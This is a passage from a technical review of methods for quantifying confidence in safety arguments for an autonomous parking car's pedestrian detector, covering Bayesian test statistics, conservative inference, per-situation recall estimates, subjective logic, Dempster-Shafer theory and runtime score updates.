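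The tests also have to be independent. At ten frames per second, 2,994 frames make up about five minutes of video, and a detector that misses a person in one frame will probably miss them in the next. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) uses the Klotz model for this situation, which adds a second parameter, the probability that a test fails if the previous one failed. If a detector fails 1 test in 1,000 and the failures are independent, it has a 5 per cent chance of passing all 2,994. If the overall failure rate is the same but a test that follows a failure has a 90 per cent chance of failing too, the chance of passing them all rises to 74 per cent, because the failures come in long but rare runs that a test campaign can easily miss.

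Finally, the tests need an accurate oracle, which is the means of deciding whether the system passed each test. For an object detector, the oracle is usually the set of labels. If the labellers overlooked half of the pedestrians that the detector misses, half of its failures would count as passes, and 2,994 passes would support a failure-rate limit of only about 1 in 500.

The right answer is harder to determine on the road because, after the emergency brake stops the car, nobody can observe what would have happened without braking. A safe outcome therefore doesn't prove that braking was necessary. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, describe how analysts can reconstruct the missing outcome by simulation, but their statistics do not include the uncertainty in labels obtained this way.

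Salako and Muhammad are mainly concerned with logs that record failures without recording their type. In their example, a safety monitor makes 50,000 decisions, including two false alarms and two missed dangers. An assessor who sees only "four failures" might try to compensate with cautious assumptions, but Salako and Muhammad show that the resulting claim can still be dangerously optimistic. A parking team should therefore log missed pedestrians separately from unnecessary braking.

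### Conservative Bayesian inference

A uniform prior over a detector's failure rate makes a strong assumption, even though it looks neutral. It gives half its probability to detectors that fail more than half the time, which a handful of tests can rule out, and very little to detectors that fail slightly too often, which are much harder to identify.

In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor gives only a partial statement of prior belief instead of a full distribution, such as "I am 50 per cent confident that the failure probability is at most 1 in 10,000". The result is the lowest posterior confidence given by any prior that fits the statement. Zhao and colleagues proved that the worst prior puts all its probability on two values.

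Call the confidence in the statement θ, its limit ε and the limit in the final claim L. If the detector passes all n tests, the worst prior places θ at ε, the least reliable detector that fits the statement. It places the remaining doubt just above L, where a bad detector is hardest to expose. This gives

confidence = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − L)ⁿ]

With ε at 1 in 10,000 and L at 1 in 1,000, these are the numbers of tests needed for a confidence of 0.95:

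| Prior confidence θ | Failure-free tests needed |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5,710 |
| 0.5 | 3,270 |
| 0.8 | 1,731 |
| 0.9 | 830 |

The uniform prior assigns a probability of only 0.0001 to failure probabilities up to 1 in 10,000. With θ set to 0.0001, the conservative method would need about 13,500 tests, 4.5 times as many as with the uniform prior. The difference comes entirely from how each method distributes the remaining probability.

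If ε is at least L, the worst-case confidence is 0 however many tests the detector passes, because the statement is then compatible with a detector that misses the target. A single failure proves that p is not 0, so a prior with all its favourable probability at 0 would also reduce the confidence to 0. Zhao and colleagues therefore ask for a lower limit on p as well. For fatal road accidents, they suggest basing this limit on events that no software could prevent, such as a burst tyre.

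An assessor may care less about p than about whether the software will get through the next year of driving without failure. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako (2025) derives the worst-case probability that the software will keep operating without failure.

Conservative assumptions about p do not protect against dependent tests. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) reports that, under the Klotz model, any prior belief that failures cluster eventually undermines the conservative confidence as failure-free tests accumulate. A very long run of passes could come from a reliable detector or from an unreliable one whose failures occur in rare clusters. The remedy is to make the tests more independent, for example by using separate recordings.

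### Adding robustness checks

*A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (Zhao, Banks and colleagues, 2020) sets out a GSN argument that bases the prior confidence θ on evidence from development, including formal checks of robustness, and then updates it with operational data. Its main measure is the probability that the network misclassifies a random input from actual use.

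They illustrate the first step with inputs on a line. A verification tool proves that the network's answer stays the same within a certain distance of each known input. If these regions cover 95 per cent of the line and inputs are equally likely everywhere on it, the failure probability is at most 0.05. This holds only if the tool is sound and every point in a region has the same true label as the known input. The network must also classify the known input correctly, because otherwise it is wrong throughout the region. If the assessor is 90 per cent confident of all this, the partial statement has ε = 0.05 and θ = 0.9.

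For a target of 1 in 1,000, that statement is useless because ε is too large. The regions would have to cover more than 99.9 per cent of the inputs that occur in use. A small colour image of 256 by 256 pixels consists of 196,608 numbers, and proofs around a few thousand images cover almost none of the possible images. The framework also assumes independent trials, a fixed network and unchanging conditions of use. Zhao and colleagues present it without a case study and call assessing θ an open challenge.

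Their later work replaces the proofs with estimates. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, divide the possible inputs into small cells and estimate how often the network is wrong in each one. They weight the results by how often inputs from that cell occur in use:

failure probability = w₁λ₁ + w₂λ₂ + … + wₘλₘ

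Here λᵢ is the error rate in cell i and wᵢ is the cell's share of actual use, as in the calculation for clear weather, rain and fog. For images, Dong and colleagues first compress the data to a few dimensions to estimate the weights, then test only a random selection of regions.

Most cells contain no labelled data, so the method has the network classify random points in them and treats the majority answer as correct. A network that is consistently wrong in such a cell therefore appears to make no errors there. The published results suggest that this matters. On one artificial dataset, the ordinary test error is 8 per cent, but the method estimates a failure probability of only 0.83 per cent. The two figures should be close if the test points are representative of use. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that regions where the network performs very badly would need another way to find the correct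 label, such as asking people.

The stated uncertainty also needs checking. In the main example, the estimate is 0.4891 per cent, with an upper limit of 0.4899 per cent. That limit follows from the printed variance only if the figure is a standard deviation. If it is a variance, the limit is about 0.9 per cent.

Their test on a small ground vehicle shows why a safety argument must address both accuracy and robustness. They trained a detector for five traffic signs on deliberately altered images to make it more robust, and its average precision fell from 0.98 to about 0.81. They warn that a loss this large can make the detector less reliable overall. The method assesses only classification, and they leave localisation, timing and tracking for later, so it would not yet cover a case where the parking detector fails to detect a pedestrian at all.

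### What a test contributes to a claim

Before entering a test result in a network, an assessor has to decide how much it says about the claim. Burton and colleagues divide this judgement into four questions and apply them to test datasets and to a formal robustness analysis:

| Question | Test dataset | Robustness analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Can it expose the relevant faults? | Measures overall performance but can miss systematic faults | Looks only for sensitivity to small changes in the input |
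| Is the measurement relevant to the claim? | Yes, if the test environment matches the real one | Unclear, because it depends on assumptions about the network's inner layers |
| Is the sample representative? | Probably shares the training data's biases and may lack rare cases | Complete around each chosen image, but depends on the choice of images |
| Do the results extend to all inputs? | Only as far as the size and distribution of the data allow | No clear method |

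Each technique leaves gaps, so Burton and colleagues recommend combining several and arguing explicitly for what each one adds. They supply no probabilities, but the questions would make good parents for a testing-adequacy node. Suppose experts give each one a probability of 0.9 for a favourable answer, and the statistical result of 0.95 holds only if all four are favourable. If the answers are independent, the lower limit on confidence in the claim is

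0.9⁴ × 0.95 ≈ 0.62

Running ten times as many tests would raise this to at most 0.66. A better test set or more accurate labels would help more.

### Counting each situation separately

A single failure probability for all conditions hides which ones a detector handles poorly. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) therefore divides the ODD into situations, such as rain at night, and applies the Beta-Bernoulli update to each. It expresses the results in subjective logic, which records uncertainty separately from belief. For a yes-or-no outcome, the uncertainty is 2 / (n + 2), where n is the number of observations, so it starts at 1 and shrinks as n grows.

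They first tried the method on simulated data. Rain, wind and time of day each had two values, which gave eight situations, each with a fixed failure rate. After 5,000 simulated cycles, the estimates were close to the true rates, though the distributions for rare situations stayed wider. This confirms that the calculation works, but the simulation satisfied the method's assumptions exactly. It also always supplied the correct situation, which a real car has to infer from its sensors.

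The main experiment used YOLOv12, an object detector, and BDD100K, a set of 100,000 driving images labelled with weather and time of day. Herd and colleagues counted each labelled person in the validation images as one test and measured recall, the share of people the detector found. The last column below applies a uniform prior to their counts to show how the results could fill a node for the claim "recall is at least 0.5". That target is only an illustration and is far too low for a real car.

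| Situation | Found | Missed | Estimated recall | Probability that recall is at least 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All situations pooled | 16,101 | 8,549 | 0.653 | above 0.999 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 0.650 | above 0.999 |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 0.581 | 0.999 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 0.250 | 0.005 |

With the pooled result, the node's probability would be close to 1 in every kind of weather, whereas with separate counts it would fall sharply when the car entered fog at dawn. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance's test network lacks this kind of table.

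The estimate for fog rests on only 22 people. With a uniform prior, there is a 95 per cent probability that the true recall lies between about 0.10 and 0.44. Even the top of that range is well below the pooled recall, so the detector probably needs improvement as well as more testing. Herd and colleagues, by contrast, use fog at dawn or dusk as an example of a situation where recall looks adequate but needs more testing. The range may be too narrow because people in the same image are not independent tests, and the full count of 24,650 people comes from a validation set of 10,000 images.

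Herd and colleagues also combined the situations into one overall result, weighting each by how often it occurs in the data. The estimated recall stayed at 0.653, but the uncertainty was 21.4 times as large as in the pooled result. For bicycles, cars and trucks, the ratio ranged from 15.2 to 24.6. The extra uncertainty comes from having few observations of some situations and from not knowing exactly how often each situation occurs.

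Despite the large ratio, the effect on overall recall is modest, with the 95 per cent range widening from about 0.65–0.66 to 0.63–0.68. A single pool of about 1,150 people would give the same uncertainty, 0.00174, whereas the data contain 24,650 people. For a car in fog, the separate estimate of 0.25 matters far more.

### How sensitive the estimates are

The choice of prior hardly matters where data are plentiful. Moving from a pessimistic prior to an optimistic one changed the estimate for clear daytime from 0.6499 to 0.6503, but raised the estimate for fog at dawn or dusk from 0.22 to 0.28. In the most extreme case, the data contained one truck on a foggy night, and the detector missed it. The observed recall was 0, but the method estimated 0.33 with an uncertainty of 0.67, which means the engineers know almost nothing about this situation.

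Mistakes about the situation are more dangerous. Herd and colleagues moved up to half of the clear-daytime results into other situations to imitate a faulty weather sensor, and the estimates for those situations became too optimistic. Moving 1 per cent of the clear-daytime results, about 42 people, into fog at dawn or dusk would raise the estimated recall for that situation from 0.25 to 0.51. The uncertainty given by Herd and colleagues' formula would wrongly fall from 0.083 to 0.030, because the misplaced people count as additional evidence. They write, however, that such errors increase uncertainty.

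When the car's situation is uncertain, the method divides each result between the possible situations. With an 80 per cent chance of clear weather and a 20 per cent chance of fog, a failure adds 0.8 to the failure count for clear weather and 0.2 to the count for fog. But this split ignores the evidence that the failure provides about the situation. If the detector fails 1 per cent of the time in clear weather and 50 per cent of the time in fog, Bayes' theorem puts the probability of fog after a failure at 0.93. The method would still assign most of the failure to clear weather, making the two failure rates look more similar than they are.

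The method also treats every failure to detect a person as equally serious, although missing a nearby pedestrian in full view matters more than missing a distant one. Old results never lose weight, so the estimates can become outdated if the detector's performance changes. Narrower situations, such as people in dark clothing at night, would reveal more weaknesses, but each would contain fewer observations, so the estimates would depend more on the prior.

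### Why not one network for the whole car?

Herd and colleagues advise against a single Bayesian network for an entire vehicle. Engineers would have to identify every relevant dependency and keep the model correct as components change, and a mistake in one part could affect the rest. They add that complete statistical evidence for a whole system is usually neither available nor required. Safety arguments in industry combine numbers for selected components with qualitative reasoning for the others.

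Herd and colleagues propose a separate contract for each component, with assumptions about the situation and a guarantee for each one. The detector's guarantee could then support an assumption in the planner's contract. They have tested this only on individual components and leave the connection between contracts to future work. Engineers who join the contracts would still have to account for shared causes, such as bad weather, that affect several components.

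Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance's networks cover one component, so they largely avoid the problem of size. That problem would arise if a team combined them with similar networks for planning and braking.

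## Representing uncertainty about the probabilities

A probability of 0.9 at a node may be based on ten past cases or a thousand, and readers can't tell which from the number alone. This matters when the car drives in fog, because the table row for fog may be based on only a handful of observations. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance promise a mean, such as the likelihood of correct behaviour, and a variance to express the uncertainty. They give formulas for joint and posterior probabilities but not for the variance.

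Statisticians call uncertainty about a probability p second-order uncertainty. The variance of the node's outcome does not measure it. For a yes-or-no variable, that variance is p(1 − p), or 0.09 when p is 0.9, regardless of how many cases p is based on. A coin that landed heads 500,000 times in a million tosses has the highest possible variance, 0.25, even though we know its probability of heads almost exactly.

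### Distributions over table entries

A Bayesian network can hold this uncertainty if each table entry becomes a distribution instead of a fixed number. The Beta distribution from the test calculations suits a yes-or-no node. Its generalisation, the Dirichlet distribution, suits nodes with more states. Van Allen, Greiner and Hooper (2001, reissued 2013), in *Bayesian Error-Bars for Belief Net Inference*, use these distributions. For an entry with mean μ and Beta parameters a and b,

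variance = μ(1 − μ) / (a + b + 1)

Starting from a uniform prior, a 90 per cent success rate gives very different results for small and large samples:

| Successes | Distribution | Mean | Standard deviation | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | Beta(10, 2) | 0.833 | 0.103 | 0.59–0.98 |
| 900 of 1,000 | Beta(901, 101) | 0.899 | 0.010 | 0.88–0.92 |

The uncertainty in the entries then has to reach the network's answer. Van Allen and colleagues approximate it from how strongly the answer responds to each entry. For yes-or-no nodes with independent entries, this comes to

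variance of answer ≈ sum of (change in answer per unit change in entry)² × variance of entry

In the earlier two-node network, a passed test campaign raised the probability of the claim from 0.7 to about 0.92. The most doubtful input was the probability that an inadequate detector passes, which was set at 0.20. Suppose that input has the distribution Beta(2, 8), equivalent to evidence from about ten cases, and the other inputs are exact. The input then has a standard deviation of 0.12. The updated probability of the claim changes by 0.38 per unit change in the input, so its standard deviation is about 0.05, and it has a 90 per cent chance of lying between 0.84 and 0.98. With Beta(200, 800), equivalent to a thousand cases, that range narrows to 0.91–0.93.

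Such error bars can also expose a badly drawn network. If an expert is sure that the answer is 0.5 and the network gives 0.30 ± 0.04, Van Allen and colleagues would question the arrows. If the network gave 0.30 ± 0.25, the two answers wouldn't conflict. The error bars assume that the arrows are right, so a missing dependency doesn't widen them.

The idea is older than most work on confidence in safety arguments. Neapolitan and Kenevan (1991, reissued 2013), in *Investigation of Variances in Belief Networks*, gave each uncertain table entry its own extra parent node. They also proved, under assumptions that include Beta distributions, that before any observations the variance of a node's probability is no greater than the largest variance in that node's own table. This limit can't hold for every network, because engineers who know a node's table exactly but are unsure about its parent's probability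 are still unsure about the node's own probability.

Nakamura, Nishino and Yasuda (2026), in *Variance Computation for Weighted Model Counting with Knowledge Compilation Approach*, calculate the variance exactly instead of approximating it. They show that this is efficient for networks that are not too densely connected, provided the uncertain parameters are independent. Their method also identifies the entries whose uncertainty contributes most to the result, so a parking team can see where more data would help. They write that they know of no earlier study of this variance, apparently overlooking Neapolitan and Kenevan.

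For entries learned from data, a and b come from the counts. For other entries, an expert has to choose them by judgement, for example by saying how many cases an opinion should count as. Choosing a thousand cases narrows the error bars even if the opinion is no more accurate. *Credal and Interval Deep Evidential Classifications* (2025) warns that treating the strength of an opinion as a calibrated measure of uncertainty needs separate statistical justification.

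An expert may prefer to give a range instead of a single probability. Credal networks accept sets of possible probabilities and calculate the lowest and highest results. If the doubtful 0.20 could be anything from 0.1 to 0.4, the posterior lies between 0.85 and 0.96. One uncertain entry is easy to handle, but Nakamura and colleagues point out that the general calculation is intractable even for sparsely connected networks where ordinary inference is fast.

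### Belief, disbelief and uncertainty

Subjective logic, which CUBICS uses for its results, expresses second-order uncertainty in a form that is easier to read. An opinion about a claim has three parts that add up to 1. With r pieces of evidence for the claim and s against it,

belief = r / (r + s + 2)

disbelief = s / (r + s + 2)

uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

The 2 is a prior weight, which keeps uncertainty at 1 until evidence arrives. A fourth number, the base rate, is the probability that the claim would have without evidence. It divides the uncertainty when somebody needs a single probability:

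probability = belief + base rate × uncertainty

| Successes | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Probability (base rate 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 0.750 | 0.083 | 0.167 | 0.833 |
| 900 of 1,000 | 0.898 | 0.100 | 0.002 | 0.899 |

With a base rate of 0.5, each opinion corresponds to the distribution Beta(r + 1, s + 1), so the probabilities equal the Beta means above.

The formula gives a misleading result if the wrong things are counted as evidence. Suppose the claim is that the detector finds at least 99 per cent of pedestrians, and in tests it finds 900 of 1,000. Counting each detection as evidence for the claim and each miss as evidence against it gives a belief of 0.898, even though the tests all but refute the claim. The belief is high because these counts measure the detector's success rate.

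Unexamined doubts cause a similar problem. *Quantitative Assessment of Assurance Cases*, from the research institute fortiss, describes a tool that derives the three values from defeaters, which are possible reasons to doubt a claim, such as a software bug. One goal is labelled 15/29 because engineers have ruled out 15 of its 29 defeaters. If the other 14 are confirmed faults, the formula above gives belief 0.48, disbelief 0.45 and uncertainty 0.06. If nobody has examined them and they count as no evidence, it gives belief 0.88 and uncertainty 0.12, which is far too favourable for a goal with 14 unexamined defeaters.

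### An operator for each relation

Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, extend subjective logic from single claims to a whole GSN argument. Evidence, goals and assumptions all receive opinions, and each type of relation has an operator:

| Relation | Operator |
|---|---|
| A premise supports a claim, or an assumption limits it | Deduction |
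| A claim needs all its premises | Conjunction |
| Any one premise is enough | Disjunction |
| Independent sources address the same claim | Cumulative fusion |

Deduction needs two further opinions for each link, one about the claim if the premise is true and one about the claim if the premise is false. A confidence argument at an assurance claim point can supply them. Fusion in effect adds the sources' evidence counts, so uncertainty falls as sources agree, but this is correct only if the sources don't share evidence.

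The worked example has three items of evidence, with beliefs of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, disbeliefs of 0, 0.1 and 0.3, and an uncertainty of 0.1 each. The first supports the goal that one hazard is under control. The other two support alternative mitigation measures for a second goal, and the top claim needs both goals. Herd and colleagues give every link a belief of 0.95 and an uncertainty of 0.05 if the premise is true, and full disbelief if it is false. Each deduction therefore multiplies belief by 0.95, leaves disbelief unchanged and assigns the rest to uncertainty.

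The table compares their results with a recalculation from unrounded values, using base rates of 0.5. Each cell lists belief, disbelief and uncertainty.

| Claim | Published | Recalculated |
|---|---|---|
| First goal (fusion) | 0.82, 0.00, 0.18 | 0.81, 0.00, 0.19 |
| Second goal (disjunction) | 0.85, 0.05, 0.10 | 0.85, 0.05, 0.10 |
| Top claim (conjunction) | 0.74, 0.05, 0.21 | 0.73, 0.05, 0.22 |

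The numerical differences are negligible, but other inconsistencies could mislead someone who copies the method. The paper's table of strategies swaps the labels for fusion and disjunction. One of the two goals that fusion combines has no evidence, so fusion doesn't change the result and the example doesn't test it. If that goal had evidence as strong as the other's, belief in the top claim would rise from 0.73 to 0.77.

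The top claim also depends on an assumption. The paper gives the same opinion for the claim with and without this assumption, which is correct only if the engineers fully believe the assumption. Another comparison labels a case "full uncertainty" but gives the assumption a disbelief of 1. If the claim fails whenever the assumption does, that input makes the claim false, whereas uncertainty about the assumption would leave the claim undecided. An engineer would respond differently to these two results.

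Fully disbelieving a claim because a premise is false is also severe. Herd and colleagues do this to be conservative about premises that a claim needs. But if an audit finds that the testers used the wrong version of the pedestrian detector, the test report is useless, though the detector may still be good. The link should then produce mostly uncertainty, because the team has lost its evidence but hasn't found a fault in the detector.

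### Dempster-Shafer methods

Dempster-Shafer theory divides a total belief of 1 among sets of possibilities, including the set "true or false", which holds the uncommitted belief. *A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment* (Guiochet, Do Hoang and Kaaniche, 2015) gives the example of an indicator light, with 0.2 assigned to "on", 0.5 to "off" and 0.3 to "on or off". The evidence therefore supports "on" to a degree of at least 0.2 and at most 0.5, which is the 0.2 plus the uncommitted 0.3.

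Idmessaoud, Dubois and Guiochet (2024), in *Confidence assessment in safety argument structure*, write the relation between premises and conclusion as logical expressions, such as "if the premise is true, so is the claim". They take the uncertainty of each expression from experts' answers, and the theory then gives a formula for the conclusion. Herd and colleagues note that this method separates doubt about each premise's link to the conclusion from doubt about the premises taken together, so experts have to supply more values.

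Dempster-Shafer theory and subjective logic describe their results in similar terms but can give different numbers. In Dempster-Shafer theory, belief that two independent premises are both true is the product of the two beliefs. For the first two goals in the worked example, that is 0.81 × 0.85, or about 0.69. Subjective logic gives 0.77 because its conjunction converts some uncertainty into belief to keep the overall probability equal to the product of the premises' probabilities. Applying Dempster-Shafer rules to the whole example gives the top claim a belief of 0.66, a disbelief of 0.03 and an uncertainty of 0.31. The lower Dempster-Shafer belief is preferable for a safety argument because it includes only support from the evidence and the links.

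The 2015 model by Guiochet and colleagues combines belief theory with Bayesian networks. It fixes disbelief at 0, so each element has a confidence g and an uncertainty 1 − g. Bayesian network software can then do the calculation, as long as users read the second state as "unknown" instead of "false". For two alternative supports, the rule is a noisy-OR without leakage. With link strengths of 0.9 and 0.7 and confidences of 0.8 and 0.7, it gives 1 − (1 − 0.9 × 0.8) × (1 − 0.7 × 0.7), or about 0.857. Guiochet and colleagues also built a 65-node network for a rehabilitation robot, which the software evaluated in a few minutes. They leave open where the input values should come from.

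Under this simplification, a failed pedestrian test can lower confidence to 0, but it can never count as evidence that the detector is unsafe. The rule for supports that are all needed has a separate flaw, which is that it caps confidence in the claim at the average of the supports' weights, even though a low weight is supposed to mean that a support matters little. If a claim rests on one support with a weight of 1, full confidence in that support gives full confidence in the claim. Adding a second support with a weight of 0.1, also with full confidence, lowers confidence in the claim to 0.55.

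The French laboratory LAAS-CNRS, where this model originated, later moved to belief functions with all three quantities, as it describes in *Safety arguments and confidence quantification*. *A qualitative counterpart of belief functions with application to uncertainty propagation* says the numbers are often a naive encoding of experts' qualitative answers, so Idmessaoud and colleagues offer a version without numbers.

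Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues (2025), in *Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic to assess confidence*, go further and allow only "true", "false" and "uncertain". A claim counts as true or false only if the knowledge behind it is strong or it is an assumption the team can control. Their example is a machine-learning tool for finding cracks in images. Its hit rate matched the experts' on the same images, but experts might find more cracks when they inspect the structure itself, so the claim that the tool is equivalent to physical inspection stays uncertain. This method avoids false precision, but any uncertainty in a required premise makes the top claim uncertain too, and the result can't show whether the doubt responsible is small or large.

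### The Bayesian reply

A Bayesian can argue that representing uncertainty about probabilities requires no new theory. An opinion in subjective logic is a Beta distribution in another notation, and a Bayesian network can hold Beta distributions in its probability tables. *Uncertainty Aware AI ML* (2018) describes such networks, called subjective Bayesian networks, and reports that the calculated uncertainty matched the accuracy of the results in networks where at most one path connects any two nodes.

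A carefully worded claim can make second-order numbers unnecessary at its node. For example, with a uniform prior, the claim "the success rate is at least 0.8" has a probability of 0.68 after 9 successes in 10 trials, and above 0.999 after 900 in 1,000. An ordinary node for this claim already reflects the amount of evidence, because the claim's probability accounts for the uncertainty about the rate.

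Only the mean matters for a single bet on the next pedestrian, but second-order uncertainty remains useful for deciding whether to collect more data. Further tests would be much more informative for the small sample. One more miss would lower its mean from 0.833 to 0.769, but would lower the large sample's mean only from 0.899 to 0.898.

The approaches also differ in how many numbers somebody has to provide. These are the minimum inputs for yes-or-no claims:

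| Approach | Each item of evidence | Each link from one premise to a claim |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bayesian network | 1 | 2 |
| Beta distributions in the tables | 2 | 4 |
| Subjective logic | 2, plus a base rate | 4, plus a base rate |
| Dempster-Shafer | 2 | 1 for each logical rule |
| Mixed model of 2015 | 1 | 1 |

When entries come from data, the second number requires no new information, because a team that calculated a success rate already has the counts. When they come from experts, it requires further judgements. Even the small example by Herd and colleagues has six supporting links and needs twelve judgements about them, and they use just two assumed values for all twelve. When they enter perfect evidence, the top claim still has an uncertainty of 0.14, all of it from the assumed uncertainty of 0.05 on each link.

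## Returning the result to the safety argument

The output node of a confidence network gives a number. Before release, engineers can compare that number with a required level and use the network to find the weakest evidence. During operation, the car can recalculate the number as the weather, light and speed change. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance use the same networks for both purposes, although confidence in a test report differs from confidence in the next few seconds of driving.

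### Scores before release

Each network belongs to an assurance claim point, the marked link between a solution and the goal above it. The data network's output is the score for Sn8.1, and the model and test networks supply the scores for Sn9.1 and Sn11.1. Each point still needs the written confidence argument that Hawkins and colleagues put there, because a reviewer can't tell from a score of 0.71 which images are missing.

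Gattani's master's thesis, *Experimental Design using Bayesian Network Simulation-based Assurance Cases* (University of Maryland, 2023), describes two uses for such scores, both taken from Nešić and colleagues. A team can accept a claim once its score exceeds a level chosen in advance, or it can look for the part of the argument where an improvement would raise the score most. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance set no required level for their three solutions. A team that chooses the level only after seeing a score of 0.78 may be tempted to set it at 0.75 so that the score passes.

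Even a confidence level chosen in advance shouldn't be the only basis for releasing a system. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) argue in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* that confidence in an assurance case cannot be reduced to a single attribute. For instance, a team developing a self-parking car could require that level and also refuse to release the car while the data has any known gap concerning pedestrians close to the bumper.

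A what-if calculation changes one input and recalculates the output. Suppose the required level for Sn11.1 is 0.80. The test set is complete with probability 0.7, its labels are accurate with probability 0.9, and the two are independent (all these values are invented). The output node has this table:

| Test set complete | Labels accurate | Probability that the evidence is good enough |
|---|---|---|
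| Yes | Yes | 0.95 |
| Yes | No | 0.40 |
| No | Yes | 0.30 |
| No | No | 0.05 |

The score is then

0.63 × 0.95 + 0.07 × 0.40 + 0.27 × 0.30 + 0.03 × 0.05 ≈ 0.71

If the team were certain that the labels are accurate, confidence would rise to 0.76, which is still too low, whereas certainty that the test set is complete would raise it to 0.90. The team should therefore work on completeness. Raising the probability that the test set is complete to 0.85 would be enough to reach the required level.

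The calculation doesn't distinguish between checking the test set and improving it. An audit that settles whether the set is complete has a 0.7 chance of raising the score to 0.90 and a 0.3 chance of lowering it to 0.28. On average the score stays at 0.71, so a team can't expect an audit alone to bring the score up to the required threshold. Collecting the missing images changes the test set and can raise the score reliably.

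### Planning the tests

Gattani applies what-if calculations to experiments that nobody has run yet. The thesis converts an assurance case into a Bayesian network, enters the results that the team expects, and varies the number of trials and the pass mark. Its first example concerns an unspecified algorithm that passes if it succeeds in enough independent trials. A correct algorithm succeeds in each trial with probability p and a faulty one with probability r. The probability of exactly k successes in n trials is

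P(k successes) = [n! / (k! (n − k)!)] × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

with r in place of p for a faulty algorithm. With three trials and at least two successes required, raising p from 0.80 to 0.98 increases a correct algorithm's chance of passing from 0.90 to over 0.99.

That figure is easy to misread. The top claim in this example is that the test results indicate a working algorithm, so its probability is the chance of a pass. Belief that the algorithm really works also depends on how often a faulty one would pass. The next table applies the formula to values from the thesis's range, with p = 0.9:

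| Trials | Successes required | Correct algorithm passes | Faulty one passes, r = 0.5 | Faulty one passes, r = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 0.97 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| 15 | 11 | 0.99 | 0.06 | 0.69 |
| 15 | 13 | 0.82 | 0.004 | 0.24 |

If a faulty algorithm fails half its trials, 15 trials will usually reveal the fault. If it fails only a quarter of them, the team has to choose between passing most faulty algorithms and rejecting nearly a fifth of the correct ones. Harder tests would help more than a different pass mark. For the parking system, that means scenes where a weak detector would probably fail, such as one with a pedestrian half hidden at dusk.

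The method's weak point is that the team has to know p and r before it runs the tests. Gattani assumes these expectations are accurate and recommends updating them as results arrive. The networks also leave out the argument's assumptions, justifications, strategies and context, because belief in them is hard to quantify. A team could therefore plan an efficient set of experiments for a claim whose context is wrong.

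### The safety ontology

Somebody also has to keep track of which score belongs to which claim and hazard. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance do this with an ontology, a machine-readable description of the kinds of things in a domain and the relations between them. It contains this chain:

hazard → top-level goal → supporting goals → solution → output node → score

The top-level goal relates to a hazard, such as failing to detect an object. Lower goals and strategies connect it to the solutions. Each solution links to an output node, which holds the score for its claim point and depends on other nodes, each with a probability table. On the hazard side, events link to the operating conditions that affect them. If the team changes its limit for fog, it can query for the hazards that fog contributes to, the goals related to those hazards and the solutions beneath those goals.

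The 48 published rules need some repair before anyone copies them. None of them connects a network node to the operating condition it represents, so a query about fog has to match names to find the right node. One rule, as printed, implies that anything with a confidence score is both a goal and a solution, but it must have been meant to say "or". The reasoning software would classify Sn8.1 as both without flagging an error, because no rule makes the two exclusive.

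The paper, including its ontology, contains no formula for combining the three scores into confidence in the top claim, and the result would depend heavily on the formula chosen. Suppose the scores are 0.90 for data, 0.85 for the model and 0.80 for tests, and the top claim needs all three solutions to be good enough. The probability that they all are is 0.61 if they are independent, but it could be anywhere from 0.55 to 0.80 without any assumption about how they are related. Independence is doubtful here because ODD sufficiency feeds into all three networks. Engineers could avoid assuming independence by joining the networks at their common nodes and calculating the probability that all three outputs are favourable. That probability would still cover only three solutions in the detector's branch, and the top claim also depends on planning and braking.

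### Recalculating during a drive

In *A New Approach to Creating Clear Operational Safety Arguments*, Fenn, Hawkins and Nicholson (2024) propose keeping the operational argument separate from the design-time one and connecting the two at "operational claim points", much as assurance claim points connect a confidence argument to a safety argument. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance do not make this separation. In their method, the car enters its current conditions into the design-time networks, which calculate new scores.

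Suppose it rains 10 per cent of the time, and ODD sufficiency has a probability of 0.6 in rain and 0.95 otherwise (invented values). Before the car observes the weather, the probability is

0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.915

When the car detects rain, the software sets the rain node to "yes" and the posterior for ODD sufficiency falls to 0.6. In dry weather it rises to 0.95. The probabilities of all nodes that depend on ODD sufficiency change too.

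This assumes the rain sensor is never wrong. If the sensor detects 90 per cent of rain but also gives a false alarm in 5 per cent of dry conditions, the probability of rain after a signal is 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.045), or about 0.67. ODD sufficiency then falls to about 0.72 instead of 0.6. Representing these errors requires separate nodes for the rain and the sensor's signal, with an arrow from rain to signal.

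### What a lower score means

Rain does not make last month's test report less trustworthy. The testers used the same version of the detector and recorded the same results as before. The rain affects only how well those results apply to the car's present situation. A network can keep these apart with one node for the report's trustworthiness and another for its relevance now. If the first has probability 0.9 and ODD sufficiency stands in for the second, the results are:

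| Weather | Report trustworthy | Results apply now | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not yet observed | 0.90 | 0.915 | 0.824 |
| Rain | 0.90 | 0.600 | 0.540 |
| Dry | 0.90 | 0.950 | 0.855 |

The 0.540 is a reason to drive more slowly or stop, but it does not justify lowering the score of Sn11.1 in the safety argument, because the 0.824 already allows for rain 10 per cent of the time. If software wrote each new value into the argument, the case for the car's safety would weaken whenever it rained and recover afterwards, even though the engineers would have nothing to correct.

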